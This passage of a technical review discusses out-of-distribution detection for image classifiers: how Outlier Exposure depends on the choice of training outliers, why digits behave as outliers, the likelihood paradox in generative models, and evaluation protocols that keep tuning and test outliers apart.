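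Changing the in-distribution data had a similarly large effect. With CIFAR-100 in place of CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 79.8% without training outliers and 79.6% with 300K Random Images. The training outliers raised AUROC from 79.3% to 88.4% on Textures but lowered it from 81.6% to 73.2% on the resized LSUN images. The training and test outliers were the same as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where OE helped on every test set. Therefore, the distance between the two outlier sets, at least as measured in a fixed feature space, can't explain why the average gain disappeared.

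They also fine-tuned CLIP, a large model trained on pairs of images and captions, using YFCC-15M as outliers. They used more than twenty datasets in turn as in-distribution data and tested on the others. This time they saw no clear relation between distance and performance. They attribute this to CLIP having already been trained on YFCC-15M, so that treating those pictures as outliers damaged features it had learned.

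### Results on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues found that OE made detection worse on larger images. They compared a ResNet-50 trained without outliers to ones trained with outliers from Places or YFCC-15M. Their tests included new ImageNet classes, unseen bird species, and unseen car and aircraft models. Each pair of figures in the table gives the AUROC for easy and hard outliers.

| Test | No training outliers | Places | YFCC-15M |
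|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet images | 67.9 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Artistic versions of ImageNet objects | 86.7 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Unseen ImageNet classes | 80.3 / 75.1 | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.4 / 72.6 |
| Unseen birds | 88.3 / 79.3 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 75.2 / 70.3 |
| Unseen cars | 94.0 / 82.2 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 84.0 / 71.3 |
| Unseen aircraft | 90.7 / 82.6 | 88.4 / 79.2 | 74.2 / 66.6 |
| Overall | 82.7 | 78.9 | 71.5 |

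The last figure for YFCC-15M may be wrong, since the ten individual scores average 74.0%. Either way, both outlier sets lowered the overall score.

Wang and colleagues see this as evidence for their explanation, because the distance between training and test outliers is greater here than in the CIFAR experiments. But much else also changed, including the number of classes, the image size, the network and the kind of test. The first two rows use familiar classes in an unfamiliar style, which aren't OOD inputs in the usual sense. The bird, car and aircraft tests require very fine distinctions, and random photographs are unlikely to help a network tell one species of bird from another. Places slightly raised AUROC on unseen ImageNet classes, the row closest to the usual task.

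One of their tests uses Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds from Places. Adding Places as training outliers lowered the bird classifier's AUROC from 81.9% to 79.3% on the easy images and from 75.2% to 73.9% on the hard ones. One might expect this overlap to raise the score, because the classifier has seen that kind of background labelled as unfamiliar.

OE can help on ImageNet. Shen and colleagues used outliers from ImageNet-21K-P, the cleaned version of the full ImageNet collection, and tested on plants and animals, scenes and textures. AUROC rose from 76.7% for an ordinary classifier with MSP to 81.6% with OE. Accuracy on ImageNet also rose, from 68.7% to 75.9%, so the extra training did more than change how the model treats outliers. Their tests are also coarser than the bird and car tests, so it's hard to say how much of the difference from the previous table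 comes from the choice of training outliers.

#### A method that depends more on its outliers

Shen and colleagues designed RecOE, which uses the training outliers differently from OE. It fits one subspace, a small set of directions in feature space, to the in-distribution images and another to the training outliers. To score a new image, RecOE reconstructs its features from each subspace and compares the two errors. An image counts as more likely to be out-of-distribution if the outlier subspace reconstructs it better.

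They also compared RecOE with OE in the smaller experiment described earlier, with 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and 800 as training outliers. FPR95 here is the share of outliers that the detector accepts.

| Setting | OE: AUROC | RecOE: AUROC | OE: FPR95 | RecOE: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet-1K, with ImageNet-21K-P outliers | 81.6 | 91.1 | 61.9 | 36.3 |
| 100 classes, with 800 classes as outliers | 85.8 | 80.8 | 69.2 | 63.6 |

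RecOE went from leading by 9.5 points in AUROC to trailing by 5.0, although its FPR95 was still lower. Shen and colleagues take the lower FPR95 as a sign that RecOE doesn't rely solely on a diverse outlier set. The reversal in AUROC arguably suggests the opposite. RecOE models the training outliers explicitly, so a narrower set may be a poor reference for inputs unlike those it contains.

However, the in-distribution set also shrank, from 1,000 classes to 100. A classifier with fewer classes has less varied features, so either the smaller in-distribution set or the different outliers could have reversed the ranking. Training on the same 100 classes with ImageNet-21K-P outliers, after removing those classes from the outliers, would isolate the effect of the outlier set.

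### How few outliers are enough

If OE needed examples of the kinds of outlier in the test, a small random sample would rarely be enough. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) tested small samples on a simpler task, where one class of a dataset, such as ships, is normal and the other classes are anomalies. They trained an ordinary two-class classifier to separate the normal class from random photographs.

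On 30 ImageNet classes, about 256 random outliers were enough for the classifier to outperform CSI, the best earlier method trained without outliers or a pretrained network. CSI had an AUROC of 91.6%, and the classifier reached 97.7% with all the outliers. The outliers came from the full ImageNet collection with the ImageNet-1K classes removed, including the 30 classes in the test. A sample of 256 covers only a small fraction of the roughly 21,000 remaining categories, so on this task a large gain doesn't require training outliers that match the test.

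Liznerski and colleagues found a similar result when they used CIFAR-100 classes as training outliers for CIFAR-10. Even one outlier class worked fairly well. For example, a network trained to tell automobiles from beavers was competitive at flagging the other CIFAR-10 classes, which don't include beavers. Adding more outlier classes improved the results. Class overlap can't explain these results, but the source and format that the two CIFAR sets share might.

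#### Choosing a single outlier

Liznerski and colleagues also trained with just one outlier. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best candidates, to find the single images that gave the highest and lowest AUROC. On ten ImageNet classes, the ordinary classifier's AUROC averaged 75.5% with the best image for each class and 26.3% with the worst, a difference of 49 points.

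These results are extremes because the search chose each image by its score on the test outliers. This is a severe form of tuning overlap, and finding the best image this way requires knowing the test outliers in advance. The results still show that the choice of outliers matters a great deal when there are very few.

They also tested a detector that is less sensitive to this choice. Their *hypersphere classifier* learns to place the features $\phi(x)$ of normal images near zero and those of outliers further away, and estimates the probability that an image is normal as $e^{-\|\phi(x)\|^2}$. Because it pulls all normal images together, it can detect some unusual images even without good training outliers. With its best single outlier image, it reached 79.3% on the ten ImageNet classes. It beat the ordinary classifier when both had only a few outliers, but the ordinary classifier overtook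 it at 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet.

Outliers that resembled the normal class in colour appeared more often among the worst single images than among the best. This seems to conflict with the advice to use outliers close to the in-distribution data, but that advice may apply only when the training set is large enough to include other kinds of outliers too.

#### Where random photographs don't help

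The small outlier samples worked best when the normal data was a single class. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed the task so that all classes but one were normal, they needed more outliers to get good results. An OE classifier for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 also has to cover many classes, so the result with 256 outliers probably doesn't apply to it.

Random photographs were of little use as training outliers for finding manufacturing defects, such as damaged screws. The hypersphere classifier had an AUROC of about 70% and the ordinary classifier 66%, compared with around 99% for a specialised method. Adding more photographs made almost no difference. These defects differ from the normal images in small details, much like the unseen birds and cars in the ImageNet tests.

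### Mixing in-distribution images into the outliers

Replacing one outlier set with another also changes how many in-distribution objects are among the outliers. Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, varied this share directly. They used half of the CIFAR training images as usual and mixed the other half, without labels, into 300K Random Images. They trained with OE and with their own method, TaylorOE, and scored both with the energy score. The table shows average AUROC on six test sets.

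| CIFAR images among the outliers | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-10, TaylorOE | CIFAR-100, OE | CIFAR-100, TaylorOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| 10% | 98.8 | 98.9 | 89.4 | 91.6 |
| 25% | 98.7 | 98.8 | 88.0 | 91.6 |
| 50% | 98.3 | 98.7 | 85.0 | 91.2 |
| 90% | 95.6 | 98.1 | 74.6 | 88.0 |
| 95% | 92.2 | 97.5 | 71.9 | 84.6 |

Without any training outliers, AUROC was 91.8% for CIFAR-10 and 79.5% for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, OE was still slightly better than using no outliers even when 95% of the "outliers" were CIFAR images. On CIFAR-100, it was worse than using none when 90% or more were CIFAR images.

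With clean outliers, AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose by more than ten points. Wang and colleagues had found no average gain on CIFAR-100 with the same training outliers and the same six test datasets. This again suggests that the training recipe caused the difference, though the two experiments also used different networks and scores.

If Tiny ImageNet's training images are as contaminated as Yang and colleagues found its test images to be (12% for CIFAR-10 and 25% for CIFAR-100), OE would do about 0.1 points worse on CIFAR-10 and 2 points worse on CIFAR-100, going by the table. The true effect may be larger, since relabelling such images considerably improved Yang and colleagues' results. Their contaminating images came from Tiny ImageNet and looked somewhat different from CIFAR images, whereas Fukuda and Aizawa used actual CIFAR images.

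TaylorOE reduces the damage by changing the outlier loss. As the earlier truck example showed, most of OE's loss on a confident prediction comes from the classes with tiny probabilities. Each class contributes in proportion to $-\log p$, which grows without limit as its probability $p$ approaches zero. In-distribution images usually get confident predictions, so they dominate the loss. Fukuda and Aizawa write the logarithm as an infinite sum and keep only the first $t$ terms:

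$$-\log p \approx \sum_{n=1}^{t}\frac{(1-p)^n}{n}.$$

With $t=30$, the penalty for $p=0.1$ is still about 2.3. The penalty for a probability of one in a million falls from 13.8 to 4.0, and is hardly larger for smaller probabilities. Training therefore does little to reduce the network's confidence on images it classifies very confidently. But the network also learns less from true outliers that get very confident predictions, which are the ones a detector most needs to correct.

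### Changing the labels instead of the images

OE gives every training outlier the same uniform target. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that this discards useful information. For a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, a school bus is an outlier, but it resembles a truck more than a cat. A uniform target teaches the network to treat all three classes as equally likely for the bus.

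Their method, Adaptive Confidence OE, uses a softened version of the network's own prediction as the target, dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax. Suppose the logits for a school bus are 4 for "truck" and 0 for both "cat" and "dog". The ordinary softmax gives "truck" a probability of 0.96. With $T=4$ this falls to 0.58, and "cat" and "dog" get 0.21 each. As $T$ grows, the target approaches the uniform one that OE uses. The method learns $T$ during training, balancing closeness to a uniform target against closeness to the network's current prediction.

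Wan and colleagues report a lower FPR95 than OE in all their main comparisons. For CIFAR-10, the reduction was about 2.4 percentage points on near test outliers and 2.5 on far ones. For a 200-class version of ImageNet, it was about 2.0 and 2.1 points. For CIFAR-100, it was only 0.6 points on near outliers but 9.1 on far ones.

Their theory supports the idea only indirectly. It gives an upper limit on the gap between the average scores of in-distribution images and outliers, and raising that limit doesn't guarantee a larger gap. The CIFAR-100 result also doesn't quite fit the school-bus explanation. Resemblance to particular classes should matter most for near outliers, which look like the in-distribution images, but the method helped least with those.

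## SVHN and MNIST digits as outliers

In experiments with CIFAR classifiers, the house numbers of SVHN and the handwritten digits of MNIST are usually test outliers. They are two of the four test sets in OpenOOD v1.5's far group for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues put them there because digits differ from CIFAR's objects in both meaning and low-level statistics, such as contrast and the amount of fine detail. A few researchers have used digits as training outliers instead, but the resulting detectors didn't do well on other outliers.

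### SVHN as training outliers for CIFAR-10

A year before Outlier Exposure (OE), Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, trained classifiers to give near-uniform predictions on outliers. Their outlier loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the classifier's output, equals the OE outlier loss minus the constant $\log k$, so the two losses have the same gradient.

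One network was trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as training outliers, and another on SVHN with CIFAR-10 as outliers. The table shows AUROC with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score.

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10 classifier, no outliers | CIFAR-10 classifier, SVHN outliers | SVHN classifier, no outliers | SVHN classifier, CIFAR-10 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the training outlier set | 46.6 | 99.9 | 62.6 | 99.9 |
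| Tiny ImageNet | 39.6 | 31.8 | 64.6 | 100.0 |
| LSUN | 40.7 | 34.8 | 61.8 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 10.2 | 14.1 | 72.0 | 100.0 |

The CIFAR-10 detector got worse on both sets of photographs, though it would have looked almost perfect if SVHN had been the only test set. Lee and colleagues suspect that SVHN doesn't cover the other test outliers. The network can meet the training objective by learning what house numbers look like, without learning to detect photographs of unfamiliar objects. This resembles the one-dimensional example in which all the training outliers lay on one side of the data.

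In the other direction, with CIFAR-10 images as the training outliers, the gains extended to every test set. Tiny ImageNet and LSUN aren't very demanding tests because they also consist of photographs, so the gain on noise is more impressive.

The size of the effect might be different for a better classifier. Without training outliers, Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 46.6% on SVHN, compared with 91.8% for the one used by Hendrycks and colleagues. It was also much less accurate on CIFAR-10, at 80.1% compared with about 95%. The direction of the effect seems reliable, because Lee and colleagues' other metrics also got worse on both sets of photographs.

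#### Generated images instead of house numbers

Lee and colleagues then replaced SVHN with images from a GAN, which they trained together with the classifier. The GAN has an extra penalty for images that the classifier labels confidently, which pushes the images towards the edge of the in-distribution data.

At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the detector caught 14.0% of LSUN scenes when trained without outliers, 10.5% when trained with SVHN outliers and 39.1% when trained with the GAN. The GAN needed no outlier dataset for training, but Lee and colleagues tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each outlier set. SVHN was therefore a source of training, tuning and test outliers in the same paper.

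This comparison is better evidence that SVHN was a poor set of training outliers than that the GAN method works well. When Hendrycks and colleagues reran the GAN method without tuning it to the test sets, AUROC improved slightly, as mentioned earlier, but the average false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers rose from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network with photographs from Tiny Images lowered the rate to 11.8%.

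### Training outliers for digit classifiers

*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) trained an MNIST classifier with handwritten letters as outliers. The letters, like MNIST's digits, came from NIST. One of the paper's two methods, the entropic open-set loss, uses the same uniform target as OE.

The other, Objectosphere, adds a term for the feature vector $F(x)$, the list of numbers from which the network computes its logits:

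$$\lambda\,\|F(x)\|^2 \ \text{for outliers}, \qquad \lambda\,\max(\xi-\|F(x)\|,\,0)^2 \ \text{for digits}.$$

This shrinks the feature vectors of outliers towards zero and pushes those of digits above a minimum length $\xi$. If the final layer has no bias terms, a zero feature vector makes every logit zero, so the prediction is exactly uniform.

The table shows the percentage of MNIST test digits that the network both classified correctly and accepted, at a confidence threshold where it accepted 1% of the outliers. Unlike AUROC, this measure also depends on the classifier's accuracy.

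| Test outliers | No training outliers | Background class | Entropic open-set loss | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | 7.8 | 75.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| NotMNIST (letters in printed fonts) | 49.5 | 90.7 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 97.9 |

The training letters overlap with the classes in NotMNIST, which consists of the letters A to J. But the detectors trained with letters did about as well on Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, which has different characters. Class overlap therefore isn't needed for a large gain here. The training and test outliers are still similar in that all of them are isolated written characters.

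Dhamija and colleagues report that training with letters as outliers protected the classifier against CIFAR images, but training with CIFAR images didn't protect it against letters. They give no figures for the CIFAR-trained classifier. Their explanation is that CIFAR images are too different from MNIST digits to teach the network much, while letters share many features with digits.

Photographs worked much better for Hendrycks and colleagues, who trained an SVHN classifier with Tiny Images as outliers. At the threshold that catches 95% of outliers, the false alarm rate fell from 6.3% to 0.1% averaged over nine test sets, and from 6.4% to 0.1% on one of them, which contains photographed characters. That set lacked the hardest cases because Hendrycks and colleagues had removed the digits, along with letters such as "O" and "l" that can look like digits.

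The two results may not conflict. SVHN and Tiny Images are both sets of small colour photographs, so a network can't separate them by colour or background alone. A network trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR photographs can use those cues to separate them, and letters on a plain background then look like digits. Tiny Images probably also includes some lettering, and the SVHN classifier already detected letters well without OE, with an AUROC of 97.9%.

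Hendrycks and colleagues also mention preliminary experiments with MNIST, in which training on Tiny Images raised AUPR from 94.2% to 97.0%. AUPR averages the share of flagged images that are really outliers. For example, if the only two outliers rank first and third in suspicion, with a digit between them, the shares at the two outliers are 1 and 2/3, so AUPR is about 83%.

The MNIST result closes about half the gap to a perfect score. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report scores for individual test sets, so the gain might come from easy outliers rather than letters or other characters.

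### Why SVHN is often easy for a CIFAR classifier

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the largest activation after each of its four blocks of layers. For images of the other six classes, the activations were much the same as for images of the four training classes in the early blocks and differed only in later blocks. SVHN images, which show house numbers, produced very different activations from the first block onward.

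Early layers respond mainly to edges and textures. These are similar across all CIFAR-10 classes but different in house numbers. Wang and colleagues also noticed that some datasets with very unusual early activations, including SVHN, look more like familiar data in later layers. A score that uses only the network's final output might therefore miss some of the difference.

In *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) tested how much easier SVHN is to detect than held-out CIFAR-100 classes. They trained classifiers on some of the CIFAR-100 classes and scored them with MSP, repeating this with 1,000 random seeds. AUROC was generally higher on SVHN than on the held-out classes, but it tended to be lower on random noise. Noise looks even less like a CIFAR photograph, so looking very different from the in-distribution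 data doesn't guarantee that an outlier is easy to detect.

SVHN's advantage isn't universal either. The next table shows Hendrycks and colleagues' results on SVHN and on the CIFAR dataset the classifier wasn't trained on. FPR95 here is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as out-of-distribution.

| Classifier | Test outliers | AUROC without OE | AUROC with OE | FPR95 without OE | FPR95 with OE |
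|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.8 | 98.4 | 28.8 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 | 43.5 | 28.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.4 | 86.9 | 69.3 | 42.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 64.9 | 62.1 |

Without OE, the CIFAR-100 classifier was worse at detecting SVHN images as outliers than CIFAR-10 images. OE reversed the order by improving AUROC on SVHN by 15.5 points, but it barely improved AUROC on CIFAR-10, whose photographs show objects similar to those in CIFAR-100.

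Dhamija and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from half of the CIFAR-100 superclasses (groups of related classes). They tested it on the other half and on SVHN, again at a threshold that let through 1% of outliers. With the entropic open-set loss, the share of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified and accepted rose from 23.4% to 35.0% against CIFAR-100 but fell from 46.0% to 42.8% against SVHN. The objectosphere loss raised both shares, to 36.0% and 50.7%. Training on one kind of photograph may therefore help with other photographs but not with digits, depending on the method.

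### What an average that includes digits says about harder cases

With OE, the CIFAR-10 classifier of Hendrycks and colleagues had an average FPR95 of 9.5% across eight test sets, but about three times that on CIFAR-100, the hardest of them. SVHN accounts for little of this difference, since leaving it out would raise the average only to 10.2%.

Digits matter more in the OpenOOD far group, where they count for half of the average. Zhang and colleagues report that OE has a far AUROC of 96.0% and a near AUROC of 94.8% on CIFAR-10. If OE scored 100% on both digit sets, its average on the other two far sets, Textures and Places365, would be only 92.0%. This is a lower bound calculated from the far average, not a measured result, but it shows that the digit sets could raise the far average by up to 4 points.

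Ranking detectors by their average on the far group can also give the wrong order for near outliers. For CIFAR-10, LogitNorm, a method that trains without outliers, scores higher than OE on the far group (96.7% to 96.0%) but lower on the near group (92.3% to 94.8%).

For CIFAR-100, the far group isn't even the easier one for OE:

| Detector for CIFAR-100 | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, no training outliers | 80.3 | 77.8 |
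| OE | 88.3 | 81.4 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high near score to the training outliers, TIN-597, which resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the near test sets. The two share no classes, but both come from ImageNet. Several detectors that don't train on outliers did better than OE on the far group. An average that includes digits can therefore understate performance on near outliers as well as overstate it, so the near result has to be measured separately.

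### Generative models that rate digits as more likely

Digits are not easy outliers for every kind of detector. A generative model learns the probability density of its training images, and a natural way to detect outliers is to flag images with a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried this with Glow, a model built from invertible steps that allow an exact calculation of the density. They report bits per dimension,

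$$-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D},$$

where $D$ is the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher density. Fashion-MNIST, in the second row of the table, contains pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST.

| Glow trained on | New images from the same dataset | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST) |

In both cases the model assigned a higher density to the digits than to new images of the kind it was trained on. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same problem with two other types of generative model, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. But a Glow model trained on SVHN doesn't assign a higher density to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN.

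#### Why the density is higher

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to SVHN images having a mean close to that of CIFAR-10 but a lower variance, so that in a sense SVHN sits inside CIFAR-10.

A simplified example shows why this matters. Let in-distribution images have 3,072 independent values from the normal distribution $N(0,1)$, and let outliers have values from $N(0,\tfrac14)$. Suppose the model has learned the in-distribution density perfectly. Its logarithm is then

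$$\log p(x) = \text{constant} - \tfrac12\|x\|^2.$$

The squared length $\|x\|^2$ is about 3,072 for an in-distribution image and about 768 for an outlier. The outlier's log density is therefore higher by about 1,152, and a detector that flags low densities would have an AUROC of almost 0%. Yet the two kinds of image are easy to tell apart by length. The density is highest near the centre, but that region has so little volume that in-distribution images almost never fall in it.

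The density ratio gives another way to see the problem. As explained earlier, scoring by density alone ranks images the same way as an ideal discriminator trained against uniform noise. House numbers have smooth backgrounds and little fine detail, so they look even less like noise than CIFAR photographs.

Experiments with image complexity support this. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) tested a Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, on noise images simplified in steps, from unaltered noise to a single flat colour. The model assigned higher densities to simpler images. Across datasets, replacing the density with a measure of complexity barely changed detection performance.

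Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found the same tendency within the CIFAR-10 test set. They ranked the images by density under several models and by how small each image becomes under JPEG compression. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.90 for PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN) and 0.76 for a diffusion model. They also retrained Glow on only the lowest-density training image, and its ranking of the test images still had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with the original model's. The tendency therefore doesn't depend on having many simple images in the training data.

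Researchers still disagree about the cause. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) lists earlier explanations based on entropy and on the fact that density rankings depend on how the data is encoded. It proposes another based on intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways images can vary.

According to *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023), the SVHN test images seem to come from a simpler distribution than the training images. Papers usually take their outliers from the test images, which might make this failure look slightly worse than it would with other SVHN images.

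#### What OE changes

Hendrycks and colleagues applied OE to PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, with Tiny Images as training outliers. A density model has no class probabilities to make uniform, so they compared pairs of images instead. For an in-distribution image $x$ and an outlier $x'$, the loss is

$$\max\{0,\; n + \ell(x) - \ell(x')\},$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $\ell$ is the negative log density. The loss reaches zero when the outlier's negative log density is higher by at least one unit per pixel. The model therefore has to learn to compare CIFAR images with other photographs, not just with noise.

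| Test outliers | AUROC without OE | AUROC with OE | FPR95 without OE | FPR95 with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 15.8 | 75.8 | 98.8 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.4 | 68.5 | 96.1 | 89.8 |
| Textures | 69.4 | 88.8 | 96.8 | 48.9 |
| Average of eight sets | 65.8 | 83.7 | 66.6 | 46.4 |

The 60-point gain on SVHN is the largest in the experiment, although the training outliers were general web pictures rather than a set of digits. Any printed digits in Tiny Images seem unlikely to explain most of the gain. The detector was still of little practical use on SVHN, because catching 95% of the house numbers meant falsely flagging 86.9% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 4.8% for the CIFAR-10 classifier trained with OE.

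## Evaluations that keep training, tuning and test outliers apart

Zhang and colleagues describe leaks from the test outliers as pervasive, including overlap with the outliers used for tuning. They built OpenOOD v1.5 partly to prevent these leaks. An earlier protocol, OD-test, scores a detector only on outliers from a dataset that was not used to train or tune it.

### Settings chosen on samples of the test outliers

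Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's two settings separately for each test outlier set, using samples from that set. Adjusting only two numbers can't fit a detector very closely to a particular kind of outlier.

The Mahalanobis detector, which Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, has more to adjust. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe how it works. In each layer $\ell$ of a trained classifier, it computes the average feature vector $\mu_{\ell,c}$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$ for all the classes. It then measures how far a new image's features $h_\ell(x)$ lie from the nearest class:

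$$M_\ell(x)=\min_c\,\big(h_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)^{\top}\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\big(h_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big).$$

The outlier score is a weighted sum of these distances, $\sum_\ell w_\ell M_\ell(x)$. The detector slightly changes the input image before scoring it, and the size of that change is another setting.

A logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, learns the weights $w_\ell$ from in-distribution images and sample outliers. If those outliers come from the test outlier set, the last step of the detector is trained on the same kind of outlier it is tested on. For example, if the resizing noise in LSUN pictures mainly affects the early layers, the regression can give those layers more weight, which may not help detect other outliers.

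A detector could score high on the usual test sets without access to such samples. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare the Mahalanobis detector with one based on Gram matrices. The Gram matrix detector needs no outliers and checks whether correlations between features fall outside the range seen in training. The table shows the percentage of outliers each detector caught while accepting 95% of in-distribution images.

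| In-distribution data | Test outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned with outliers | Gram matrices, no outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 97.1 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.9 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9 | 96.6 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 85.8 |

The two largest gaps favour the Mahalanobis detector, though. Because the methods differ in much more than tuning, the table doesn't isolate its effect.

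Zhang and colleagues retested ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector with tuning outliers separate from the test outliers. For CIFAR classifiers, they held out 1,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures from 20 classes and left those classes out of the tests. For ImageNet classifiers, they held out 1,763 pictures from OpenImage-O. They chose the settings with the highest AUROC on these held-out pictures. The table shows AUROC on near and far test outliers, with maximum softmax probability (MSP) for comparison.

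| In-distribution data | MSP, near / far | ODIN, near / far | Mahalanobis, many layers, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 82.9 / 88.0 | 60.4 / 73.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 46.3 / 66.0 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 83.3 / 90.1 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 54.3 / 69.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 / 85.2 | 74.8 / 89.5 | 49.7 / 67.5 |

ODIN did worse than MSP on near outliers in every case but better on far outliers in three of the four cases, so at least some of its advantage doesn't depend on access to the test outliers.

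The Mahalanobis detector's results changed far more. In the comparison by Papadopoulos and colleagues, its AUROC was at least 98.2% on every CIFAR test. In OpenOOD v1.5, a version that uses only the last layer of features beat the many-layer version throughout, with a near-OOD AUROC of 84.2% versus 60.4% on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with layer weights tuned to one set of outliers transferring badly to others. But the network and most of the test sets also changed, and the older LSUN and ImageNet test sets contain resizing noise, so tuning is only one possible cause.

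A clean measurement would change only the tuning outliers. Liang and colleagues did roughly this for ODIN and found that the choice of outliers hardly mattered. That may not hold for the Mahalanobis detector, which has a weight to fit for every layer.

Published accounts also conflict about which data some methods were tuned on. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that a later version of ODIN, usually called Generalized ODIN, needs no outliers for tuning, but Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods tuned on test samples.

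### OD-test and the third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, argue that two datasets, one familiar and one of outliers, aren't enough to evaluate a detector. Their protocol, OD-test, adds a third:

1. Prepare the detector on in-distribution training images. For MSP, this means training an ordinary classifier.
2. Take one outlier set and find the rule that best separates it from new in-distribution images. For MSP, the rule is a confidence threshold.
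3. Swap in a different outlier set and measure how often the rule is right, counting in-distribution images and outliers equally.
4. Repeat this for every compatible combination of datasets and average the results.

Suppose the outliers in step 2 are random noise, and the classifier's confidence is below 0.5 on all of them and above 0.5 on 98% of in-distribution images. A threshold of 0.5 then has an accuracy of 99%. If the outliers in step 3 are photographs and the classifier's confidence is above 0.5 on 40% of them, the same threshold detects only 60%, and accuracy falls to (98 + 60)/2, or 79%. AUROC doesn't measure how well a threshold is placed, so OD-test is stricter than most of the tests discussed so far.

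Shafaei and colleagues used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes) in turn as in-distribution data. Their outliers also included printed letters and two kinds of noise. This gave 46 pairs of datasets for the usual evaluation and 308 triplets for OD-test.

The plain binary classifier's results changed most clearly. This network is trained from the start to separate in-distribution images from one outlier set, without class labels. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on pairs. On triplets, where the test outliers came from a new dataset, it averaged 68% with either of two network designs. Guessing gives 50%, so the classifier lost almost two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

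The more freely a method could adapt to the outliers in step 2, the more its accuracy tended to be overestimated. A binary classifier fits millions of parameters to those outliers, compared with one for a threshold on softmax confidence. ODIN did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

The fall to 68% probably overstates the problem for Outlier Exposure (OE), for two reasons. The average includes triplets in which the network trained on noise and then had to detect photographs, where poor results are expected. Each training set was a single, often narrow dataset, whereas OE usually relies on a broad collection such as 80 Million Tiny Images. Shafaei and colleagues recommend using the most varied outliers available.

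A small experiment on apple leaves suggests how much the variety of training outliers can matter. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a classifier for five leaf conditions, with a sixth output for outliers trained on 1,600 varied pictures from ImageNet-O. It reached an AUROC of at least 99.9% on cars, textures and flowers, none of which came from the training outlier set. Apple leaves look rather alike, so a rule such as "anything that isn't an apple leaf is an outlier" is easy to learn from varied examples. The network had also been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have helped.

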